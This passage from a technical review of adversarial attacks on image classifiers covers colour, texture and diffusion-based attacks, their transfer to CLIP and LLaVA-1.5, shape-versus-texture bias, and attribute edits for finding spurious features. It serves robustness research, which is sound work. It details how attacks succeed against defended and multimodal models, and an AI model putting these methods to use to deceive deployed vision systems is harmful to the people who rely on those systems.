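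Neither adversarially trained network had recoloured images in its training data, yet both classified more than half of the test images correctly under ReColorAdv. The ResNet-32 did slightly better than a ResNet-32 trained on ReColorAdv, which had 45.8% accuracy under the attack.

An unrestricted hue shift can change a pixel by far more than the 8 steps per channel that the training covered. If the largest and smallest channel values of a pixel differ by $r$ steps, a small hue shift of $\delta_H$ moves one channel by up to $6r\,\delta_H$ steps. For the brick-red pixel (200, 60, 40), $r$ is 160, so a shift of 0.0083, or 3 degrees of the colour wheel, can move a channel by 8 steps. A hue shift drawn at random from the whole wheel exceeds 3 degrees in either direction more than 98% of the time, and it can move a channel of this pixel by 160 steps.

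ReColorAdv stays much closer to the training bound. It can change each channel by up to about 25 steps in RGB, and in CIELUV it can change a channel of a mid-grey pixel by up to about 35 steps. Adversarial training therefore seems to give some protection against changes three or four times as large as the training bound, and very little against changes 20 times as large.

The random hue and saturation search did far more damage to a hardened network than ReColorAdv's gradient search did, so the quality of the search can't explain the difference. The damage also depends on more than distance. Pixel changes of at most 8 steps hurt the ResNet-32 more than either version of ReColorAdv did, because the pixel attack can choose a different change for each pixel.

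The explanation would be better supported if both tests had used the same network, since the same kind of shift fooled Fazlija and colleagues' hardened ImageNet model on only 14.2% of photographs. A tester could find out whether it holds for a given model by plotting the model's accuracy with the hue shift limited to 3, 10, 30, 90 and 180 degrees.

In the combined attacks, Laidlaw and Feizi adjust all the changes together, with a separate limit for each. Combining colour, spatial and pixel changes gives the lowest accuracies, 2.2% for the ResNet-32 and 5.7% for the TRADES network, but spatial and pixel changes alone already lower them to 2.7% and 8.6%. Colour has a larger effect when added to pixel changes alone, lowering the ResNet-32's accuracy from 30.6% to 8.9% and the TRADES network's from 53.6% to 22.0%. Adding colour barely raised the visual difference measured by LPIPS, and sometimes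 lowered it.

Running the colour and pixel attacks separately would probably have missed some of these failures. If the two attacks fooled the ResNet-32 on unrelated sets of images, it would still classify about 18% of the test images correctly under both attacks. If they fooled it on mostly the same images, which seems more likely, it would classify up to 30.6% correctly. Under the combined attack, it classified only 8.9% correctly.

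### Images made against another ImageNet model

For ImageNet, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* tests only transfer. Bhattad and colleagues made images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and then showed them to two versions of a ResNet-152. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
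| Two pixel attacks (each) | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| cAdv, hints from 1 cluster | 12.06 | 11.62 |
| cAdv, 2 clusters | 17.39 | 19.40 |
| cAdv, 4 clusters | 14.13 | 12.50 |
| cAdv, 8 clusters | 6.52 | 10.04 |
| tAdv, weight 250, one round | 10.90 | 2.10 |
| tAdv, weight 250, up to three rounds | 15.21 | 4.60 |
| tAdv, weight 1,000, one round | 19.12 | 5.59 |
| tAdv, weight 1,000, up to three rounds | 22.28 | 6.94 |

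The paper calls these figures misclassification rates, but they probably include only cases where the model gave the specific wrong label the attack was aiming for. Adversarially trained ImageNet models misclassify many unaltered photographs, so a rate of 1.38% would be remarkably low if it included every wrong label.

Adversarial training cut the success of the texture attack (tAdv) by about 70% to 80% but had no consistent effect on the colour attack (cAdv). Bhattad and colleagues observe that cAdv makes smooth changes over large areas, while tAdv changes fine detail. Training against pixel changes may mainly teach a network to ignore fine patterns, which would explain why it helps against tAdv but not cAdv.

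None of these figures shows how well the hardened network would resist a direct attack, because a transfer rate mostly measures how far two networks share the same weaknesses. The pixel attacks fooled the ordinary ResNet-152, which has no defence, only 1.08% of the time, slightly less often than the hardened version. On ResNet-50, where they could use the gradients, they succeeded at least 99.85% of the time, and they would presumably do about as well in a direct attack on the ordinary ResNet-152. In a direct attack, cAdv would keep adjusting its colour hints until the hardened network itself gave the wrong label. Natural Color Fool's 92.2% in *SCOOTER* came from such an attack on a hardened ResNet-50.

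### Attacks that the defender did not train for

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, test models on attacks that the defender may not use in training. The 2023 revision of their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has eight main attacks. Each one applies a visual effect $A$ to the image $x$ and uses the model's gradients to adjust the effect's settings $\delta$:

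$$x_{adv}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

The limit applies to the settings, not the pixels, so an effect can change the picture a great deal. Three of the effects involve colour or texture, though none of the eight recolours a picture by a single rule. Wood overlays a pattern of concentric waves, like the grain in timber. Glitch turns the picture partly grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Kaleidoscope covers the picture with coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and the brightness of their edges.

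The table gives accuracy in percent at the benchmark's medium strength. A study checked that people could still tell what the pictures showed at this strength. ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network, here pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer that was trained on unlabelled images.

| Model | Unaltered | Pixels, 4/255 | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope |
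|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-base, trained at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 47.2 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 39.7 | 17.7 | 46.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the two ResNet-50s, which differ only in their training. Adversarial training helped against Wood and Glitch but hardly at all against Kaleidoscope, whose large flat shapes resemble cAdv's blobs of colour more than fine noise. This fits the ResNet-152 results, and here the attacks were made directly on the models being tested.

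DINOv2 was far more robust to Kaleidoscope than the other models, even though it had no adversarial training, but it still failed on more than half of the images. It differs from the other models in size, training data and training method, so the table can't show which of these helped.

ConvNeXt-V2 misclassified every image under small pixel changes but classified about a third correctly under the Wood attack. This result fits poorly with Carlini and colleagues' view that a model which fails within an Lp bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that pixel robustness and robustness to unforeseen attacks are separate properties, and that testers have to measure both.

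### Vision transformers, CLIP and LLaVA

In 2025, *TRAIL* compared five colour attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. These are the percentages of wrong labels on 1,000 photographs:

| Attack | ResNet-50, attacked directly | ViT-B/32, attacked directly | ViT-B/32, images made against ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 87.0 | 83.7 | 34.0 |
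| ReColorAdv | 96.2 | 94.5 | 22.7 |
| cAdv | 97.6 | 95.9 | 35.1 |
| ColorFool | 67.3 | 70.8 | 24.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 90.3 | 85.5 | 50.3 |

The transformer was almost as easy to fool as the convolutional network when attacks targeted it directly. A tester who used only the transferred images might have concluded that the transformer withstands ReColorAdv on more than three-quarters of photographs, but it withstands the direct attack on only 5.5%.

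The researchers also tested the attacks on two large pretrained models, but only by transfer, using images produced by attacking ResNet-50. CLIP, which matches images with text, chose the best match for each image from 1,000 written labels. LLaVA-1.5 is a language model that accepts images. Because 1,000 labels would not fit in its prompt, the researchers asked it whether each image showed the correct object and counted "no" as a successful attack.

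CLIP chose the wrong label for 30.6% of the unaltered photographs. To see what an attack adds, let $b$ be the error rate before it and $s$ the error rate after it. If the attack never corrects a mistake, the share of correctly labelled photographs on which it succeeds is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

For cAdv, this is (39.6 − 30.6) / 69.4, or 13.0%.

| Attack | CLIP, wrong label (%) | CLIP, corrected (%) | LLaVA answers "no" (%) |
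|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | – | 6.9 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 37.0 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| ReColorAdv | 34.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| cAdv | 39.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| ColorFool | 33.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 38.1 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| TRAIL | 70.4 | 57.3 | 25.1 |

The colour attacks barely affected LLaVA. ColorFool's success rate of 6.4% is lower than LLaVA's error rate on untouched photographs. However, LLaVA was only asked whether the correct label applied, so a model that always answered "yes" would never fail. The test should also have included questions about wrong labels. LLaVA's figures can't be compared with CLIP's either, because LLaVA only had to accept or reject one correct name, while CLIP had to choose among 1,000.

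TRAIL's own images transferred much better. TRAIL can alter texture and shape as well as colour, so this doesn't show that CLIP is especially sensitive to colour. The results also don't show how CLIP or LLaVA-1.5 would perform against a direct colour attack. Both models are several years old, so the results are a poor guide to the multimodal models of 2026.

### A label-only attack on defended models

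*Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wang and Cullina, introduced AdvDiffEdit, an attack that uses only whether the target model's label is right or wrong. It adds some noise to a photograph and uses a diffusion model to quickly estimate how the picture would look with the noise removed. It tries up to 50 random noise patterns until one of these estimates fools the target. It then looks for similar patterns that still fool the target but stay closer to the original, and finally removes the noise in full. If the finished picture no longer fools the target, the attack starts another round with a different amount of noise. The attack takes about 1,000 queries per image and can change colour, texture and content.

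Wang and Cullina created images to fool ViT-B, a vision transformer, and tested them on four defended networks of the Inception family. AdvDiffEdit caused errors on 46.3% to 61.9% of images, Natural Color Fool on 21.5% to 51.2% and ColorFool on 10.8% to 40.0%. The networks come from a 2018 paper by Tramèr et al., who trained models on images with pixel changes, some of which were designed to fool other, fixed models. That method was mainly a defence against pixel attacks transferred from other models, so these results are little evidence of how models hardened by current methods would perform.

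There is also no figure for unaltered photographs. The closest baseline is HopSkipJumpAttack, a label-only pixel attack whose images hardly transfer. It scored between 5.2% and 12.4% on the four networks, which would probably have made many of those errors without the attack. On the most resistant network, ColorFool's 10.8% is less than six points above HopSkipJumpAttack's 5.2%. *TRAIL* reports 19.3% for ColorFool on the same network with images made against MobileNet-v2, so changing the substitute model nearly doubled ColorFool's score.

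### Faults that spoil comparisons

Counting images that the model already got wrong inflates attack success rates most for adversarially trained models, because this training usually lowers accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 mislabels 45.5% of ImageNet-UA's unaltered photographs, so an attack that changed nothing would score 45.5% if every wrong label counted as a success.

Leaving those images out can change which model looks better. Under Wood, ConvNeXt-V2-large classifies 34.4% of all images correctly and the hardened ResNet-50 23.9%, but ConvNeXt-V2-large keeps 39% of its accuracy from before the attack, while the ResNet-50 keeps 44%. Someone choosing a model should compare accuracy under attack, while someone studying what the training achieved should compare the share each model keeps. Reporting accuracy before and after the attack lets readers make either comparison.

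Giving attacks different numbers of queries can also reverse their ranking. With about 1,000 queries per image, AdvDiffEdit's average $L_2$ change was 62.1 and HopSkipJumpAttack's was 71.4. With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's fell to 10.9, while AdvDiffEdit doesn't benefit from extra queries because it stops at its first success. In their transfer tests, Wang and Cullina gave HopSkipJumpAttack 5,000 queries and an older pixel attack 20,000. They acknowledge that the attacks they compare differ in their access to the model, but they list ColorFool as needing scores or gradients, when it needs only the label.

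Tables often report transfer rates under headings such as "robustness" or "defence". Such a table should name the model that the images were made against and include results from a direct attack on the target. If a direct attack is impossible because the target is available only through a service, the tester can at least attack several substitute models and count an image as a failure when any version of it fools the target.

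The limit on the change can affect an attack's success rate more than anything else. Wang and Cullina varied the maximum amount of noise that AdvDiffEdit could add, as a fraction of the diffusion model's full range. The attack succeeded on 5.4% of images at a limit of 0.3, 30.7% at 0.4, 72.4% at 0.5 and 93.7% at 0.6. These figures cannot be interpreted without the limits, and neither can the success rate of a colour attack if the report leaves out the range of hue, or gives a cap without the colour space and the scale of its coordinates.

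## Whether reliance on texture and colour explains the failures

People name objects mainly by shape. If a classifier relies on surface texture instead, an attacker who changes an object's texture but keeps its outline should fool the classifier without changing what people call the object. The wrong label should then usually be the class that the new texture belongs to, and models that depend less on texture should be harder to fool.

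### Setting shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer to make pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a picture had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues worked with 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and bottle. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and the textures from 48 close-ups. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur, and for a bottle it was a picture of many bottles side by side. Four networks had classified every source picture correctly. The researchers combined the shapes and textures into 1,280 pictures and left out of the analysis those whose shape and texture came from the same category.

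Ten people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix. A burst of visual noise followed to cut short further processing, and they then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer.

The score, called shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

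Suppose a network labels ten pictures, and two labels match the shape, five match the texture and three match neither. Its shape bias is 2/7, or 29%, because the measure leaves out labels that match neither. If another network's labels match the shape twice, the texture twice and neither six times, its shape bias is 50%, although it recognized no more shapes. Random guessing among the 16 categories would also give about 50%.

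People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Other people, who were told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still often chose the shape. The 95.9% is not the share of pictures that people recognized, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The weakness of the ratio also matters in practice. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports the two rates used to calculate it. A ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of the pictures and the texture on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. In another comparison, a ResNet-50 first trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary one, but it named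 the shape on only 14.2% of pictures, compared with 13.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from naming the texture less often, so a tester should ask for both rates.

### Where the bias comes from

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs without learning whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

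To make texture useless, researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. When they trained and tested networks on these stylized images, a network limited to small image patches fell to 10.0% top-five accuracy, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias was now 81%, so the architecture can learn to use shape. However, its first guess was right on only 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% after normal training.

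Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using paintings. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting cues, to predict the shape's label in some runs and the texture's in others. The networks readily learned to classify by shape. The researchers then examined the usual way of training on ImageNet and found that random cropping was partly responsible for the bias towards texture. The crop may keep as little as 8% of a photograph, which is then enlarged, and this often removes the object's outline but leaves its texture.

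These are their results for a ResNet-50 as they added changes to the training. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Training | Shape's label | Texture's label | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
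| Stronger distortion, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

This time the network really did recognize more shapes. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%.

Even a texture-biased network keeps a good deal of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional stage, using the conflicting pictures. It recovered the texture's class 80.9% of the time and the shape's class 66.2%. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture. Shape became harder to recover closer to the output, so these networks seem to lose some shape information just before the final classification.

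### Whether more shape bias brings more robustness

Geirhos and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on both stylized and ordinary photographs made it more resistant to corruptions such as noise, fog and blur, which they attributed to its use of shape. Its average error on a benchmark of 15 corruptions fell from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylized images, which had an 81% shape bias, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the one trained only on ordinary photographs. The comparison is slightly biased against this network, because it also made many more mistakes on clean photographs.

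Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated shape from style. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding either stylized images or edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that keep an object's contours but not its surface texture. On 400 pictures with conflicting cues, an ordinary network named the shape 63 times, one trained with stylized images 144 times and one trained with edge maps 155 times. Scrambling the picture also hurt the edge-map network most, as expected if it relied on shape.

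Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in the training images makes a network robust to corruptions, and that shape bias is a by-product. The edge-map network had the strongest shape bias but didn't consistently resist corruptions better than the ordinary network, whereas the network trained with stylized images clearly did. The most robust network was trained on ordinary photographs blended with stylized line drawings, which restored the natural textures and greatly reduced shape bias.

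They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the settings that scale and shift its internal signals. Retraining on stylized images raised its shape bias considerably, and retraining on corrupted images raised its robustness. Like the results with linear classifiers above, this suggests that ordinary networks already have the useful features but give them little weight.

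These results concern corruptions that nobody selected to make a network fail. An attacker searches for the change that a network handles worst, and a network that tolerates ordinary fog may still fail on that change.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) rejects the original experiment's conclusion and criticises its design on three grounds. Style transfer carries over colours and small shapes along with the texture, so "texture" answers may depend on those. It also spreads the texture across the background, so the texture's class fills more of the picture than the object's shape does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

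The people told to name textures probably saw the same icons. If so, that instruction doesn't address the last complaint. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own study, but with a different task, so nobody knows how much the icons mattered.

They instead weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt smaller parts too. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to weaken colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 models classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

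| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

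The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Better training more than doubled the accuracy it retained. CLIP came closest to people on both shuffles and on smoothed texture, while EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept slightly more of its accuracy than CLIP did in greyscale (98.7%). Burgert and colleagues attribute CLIP's results to its training on pictures paired with text, and they cite a 2025 study by Gavrikov et al. as further evidence that vision-language models use shape in a more human way. But CLIP is the only vision-language model in their own comparison.

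The size of the gap between shape and texture is doubtful, because the two treatments weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape information intact, while the smoothing left about 52% of the texture. A filter that left only about 18% of the texture would presumably have lowered accuracy more, though it would also have damaged the outlines.

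Shuffling also draws a grid of false edges across the picture. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues laid the grid lines from an 8 × 8 shuffle over unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50 lost 46% of its original accuracy with the lines alone and 93% with the full shuffle, so the lines could account for about half of the damage. ConvNeXt-V2 lost only 9% with the lines and 65% with the full shuffle.

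The choice of photographs and categories probably also helped the networks. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so they may contain several good clues at once, and sorting them into 16 broad categories rarely depends on fine detail. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels, which most attacks on ImageNet models use, a ResNet-50 lost an average of 38% of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture, compared with about 20% with the 16 categories. It lost 76% when they disrupted local shape, which still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes.

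The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A network can rely on texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognise objects when only shape remains. Conflict is the more relevant case for attacks, since an attacker usually adds a misleading cue rather than just removing one. The complaint about the background also matters less here, because texture attacks such as tAdv can change the background.

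### Colour as a separate cue

The best-known evidence that classifiers associate colours with classes comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, where images took on a green tint when the target class was golf cart. This happened in the unrealistic version of cAdv, which shifted colours towards those common in photographs of the target class. In another picture, the classifier labelled a car a "tench", a kind of fish, after the attack turned the grey road beneath it blue like water.

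The attack follows the classifier's gradients, so these colours are some evidence of what raises the target's score. But Bhattad and colleagues offer the association only as a hypothesis. They illustrate it with selected pictures, and found the drift less pronounced in the realistic version of the attack. The tint may also come with finer patterns that cause much of the misclassification. A simple test would be to lay a plain green tint over several hundred ordinary photographs and count how often the label becomes "golf cart", then repeat the count with a red tint of the same strength.

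Removing colour alone has little effect on models' accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognized greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones, but they tested only objects on white backgrounds that all the networks had classified correctly in colour. In Burgert and colleagues' 16-category test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 92.4% of its accuracy without colour. When they removed both shape and texture, leaving only colour, accuracy almost disappeared.

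Burgert and colleagues also swapped the red, green and blue channels at random, which replaces the colours with wrong ones. Two of the five rearrangements are the hue shifts, by a third and two thirds of the wheel, that turned the brick-red pixel green and blue earlier. On everyday photographs, the results closely resembled those for greyscale.

Heavy reliance on colour does not easily explain the success of colour attacks. A ViT kept 97.7% of its accuracy in greyscale, yet in *TRAIL*'s tests another ViT mislabelled 83.7% of photographs after the hue and saturation search. Some of the difference comes from the number of labels, which was 1,000 in *TRAIL* and 16 in the greyscale test. The search probably accounts for more, because it tries different hues on each photograph until one works, while greyscale is a single change applied to every picture. A model can depend very little on colour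 on average and still misclassify some colouring of nearly every photograph.

Familiarity with altered images also matters. In an experiment by Hosseini et al. (2018), cited by Hermann and colleagues, networks could learn to recognize negatives (images with light and dark reversed) of a class they had seen only in ordinary photographs, provided that their training included negatives of the other classes. Colour distortion during training also raised the shape bias of Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 25.8% with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

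Colour matters much more for some classes and fields than averages over everyday photographs suggest. The ImageNet classes that depended on it most in Burgert and colleagues' test included sunglasses, coffeepots and ladles, none of which has a typical colour, unlike the lawn around a golf cart. Networks trained on medical images generally lost much more accuracy in greyscale, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on satellite images depended heavily on texture and noticeably on colour.

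Doctors use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue, so recolouring a lesion may change its correct diagnosis. A tester therefore can't assume that a model is wrong when it changes its answer.

### Which attacks the explanation covers

Texture bias best explains failures on pictures whose texture was completely replaced without using the classifier to guide the change. When texture and shape indicated different classes, Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 predicted the texture's class about four times as often as the shape's. Reliance on fine detail also fits the errors that a plain sharpening filter caused without any search for a damaging change. It also fits the confusions between dog breeds that EdgeFool caused, since coat texture is one of the few things that separate some breeds.

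Reliance on texture and colour explains tAdv's success much less well, because the attack got the classifier to output the chosen label just as often with an unrelated texture as with one from the target class.

A preference for texture over shape does little to explain why colour attacks such as cAdv and the hue search succeed, because these attacks leave most of the texture in place. Associations between classes and colours may help an attacker who wants a specific label, such as "golf cart" or "tench". They are a less convincing explanation for attacks that accept any wrong label, because networks lose little accuracy on greyscale images.

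There is only indirect evidence on whether less texture-biased models are harder to fool. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper, which found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well ImageNet models generalize. CLIP's results were close to those of humans when cues were weakened, yet TRAIL's images fooled a CLIP model more than half the time. However, TRAIL can change shape as well as texture.

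A direct test would be to train the same architecture separately on ordinary photographs, stylized images and edge maps, then fine-tune each network on ordinary photographs so that their accuracies are close. Researchers would then run tAdv and a hue search against each network, with the same limits and only on photographs that all three classify correctly. If shape bias protects a model, the edge-map network should resist tAdv at least as well as the stylized one. If the stylized network does better despite its lower shape bias, the variety of its training images is the more likely reason.

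## Using attribute edits to find spurious features

An attacker needs only one edit per photograph that causes an error, and it can be a different edit each time. A tester who wants to know what a model depends on makes the same kind of edit to many photographs and measures how far accuracy falls across all of them. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) describes a ResNet-50 that recognized a dog sled pulled by huskies but not after an edit changed the dogs to schnauzers. If the same thing happens across many dog-sled photographs, the breed is probably a spurious feature, a property that often appears with the label in the training data but doesn't make the object what it is.

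### The procedure, with a worked example

Before seeing any results, the tester lists the attributes to edit, including at least one that should make no difference. For each photograph, a generator then produces an unedited reconstruction and a version with one attribute changed. Someone who doesn't know the model's answers removes the pairs in which the edit failed or the object is no longer recognizable. The model classifies both pictures in each remaining pair. If accuracy falls on the edited pictures, the tester checks whether it also falls on real photographs that differ in the same attribute.

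Suppose that $n$ pairs remain. In $b$ of them, the model is right before the edit and wrong after it, and in $c$ of them the reverse happens. The drop in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad d\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Here is an invented example for the class "dog sled", starting from 200 photographs:

| Edit | Pairs kept | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop | 95% interval |
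|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed of dog | 180 | 34 | 7 | 15.0 points | 8.4 to 21.6 |
| Colour of sled | 190 | 11 | 8 | 1.6 points | −2.9 to 6.1 |

The model clearly does worse with another breed. The sled's colour may not matter, although 190 pairs are too few to rule out a drop of 6 points. Narrowing the first interval to 2 points either way would take about 2,000 pairs, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class. The count has to include pairs that go from wrong to right, because almost any edit flips some labels in each direction. A tester who tries 20 harmless attributes should also expect about one interval to exclude zero by chance.

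### Editing real photographs

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 11 edits to each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs from 373 classes, mainly animals. To change an object's size or position, they cut it out, filled the hole, and used a diffusion model to blend the altered object back into the scene. To make the background busier or plainer, they had the diffusion model redraw it while raising or lowering the strength of its spatial frequencies.

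The first row of this table gives accuracy on the original photographs, in percent. The other rows give the drop in points.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 92.7 | 82.0 | 96.4 |
| Noise added and removed, no edit | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Plainer background | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Object shrunk to 10% of the picture | 7.3 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
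| Object shrunk to 5% | 21.3 | 25.5 | 9.5 |
| Object shrunk to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 32.5 | 12.4 |

Accuracy fell even against a plain background, where Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to see, so a busy background can't explain the whole 13.4-point drop for the ResNet-50. Some of the drop may come from losing a familiar background, which would be a spurious feature, and some from the redrawing. The 26-point drop for position includes the effect of size, because Li and colleagues moved only objects that they had already shrunk to 5% of the picture. Moving them lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 5 further points.

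LANCE edits a photograph through its caption. One model describes the photograph in a sentence, and a language model fine-tuned on about 600 examples changes one part of that sentence: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (e.g. from a photo to a painting). A diffusion model then redraws the photograph to match. Because the language model generates the edits, the tester doesn't have to think of every attribute in advance. One edit changed a dog's breed, which few people would have thought to list.

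Prabhu and colleagues tested 15 ImageNet classes for which models were known to rely on context. Average accuracy was lower on the edited pictures than on the originals by 5.8 points for a ResNet-50, 6.4 for a vision transformer, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. With roughly 750 pictures in each set, treating the sets as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the ConvNeXt drop is only just distinguishable from chance. They did not compare each original with its edited version, which would probably have given a narrower interval from the same pictures.

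They also ranked the types of edit by how much the model's confidence in the right label changed, and background edits had the largest effect. This measure counts increases and decreases in confidence equally, so the ranking shows which edits affect the model but not which ones harm it.

### When the edit changes something else

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate images from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right. Nearly all the generated plates were empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the errors may come from the missing food rather than the grass.

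To separate the two, the researchers generated plates that looked like ImageNet's. They used Textual Inversion, which learns a new "word" from a class's training photographs without changing the diffusion model. Prompts with the new word produced plates with food, and the classifier's accuracy on these was 90% with no stated background and 75% on grass. Accuracy fell to 6% when the prompts asked for empty plates. The researchers then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, and the classifier's answers again indicated that the missing food was the problem. Collecting more pictures of plates on grass, as the first result suggested, would have done little to fix it.

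This test uses new pictures rather than edits of a particular photograph, so it compares groups of pictures. Editing a photograph keeps more of the scene the same but, as with the face editors, one change can still cause others. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race.

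Newer editing models accept detailed instructions, which may help. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) generates training pictures under rules that each edit may change only one object or one attribute and must leave exactly one right answer. The image editor completed 4,396 of 5,079 edits (86.6%), at about 0.15 yuan each. A tester could use the same rules, but would still have to check that the editor had followed them.

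### Generator artefacts and filters

In LANCE, reconstruction alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In ImageNet-E, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for the ResNet-50 and 4.9 points for CLIP without fine-tuning, nearly a third of CLIP's 15.3-point drop on busier backgrounds.

Reconstructing an image without editing it can't reveal damage that only an edit causes. When Li and colleagues shrink an animal, the generator has to fill in the area that the animal no longer covers. A better control is an edit of the same size that should make no difference. For the size test, the tester could remove the object, fill the hole, and put it back at its original size in a slightly different place.

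As another control, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) regenerates the unedited pictures with the image model that made the edited ones, so that both sets share its style. The paper also reports that many edits failed, which fits image models' tendency to draw things the usual way. A tester may therefore lose more of the unusual edits than the ordinary ones, and the unusual edits are often the most informative.

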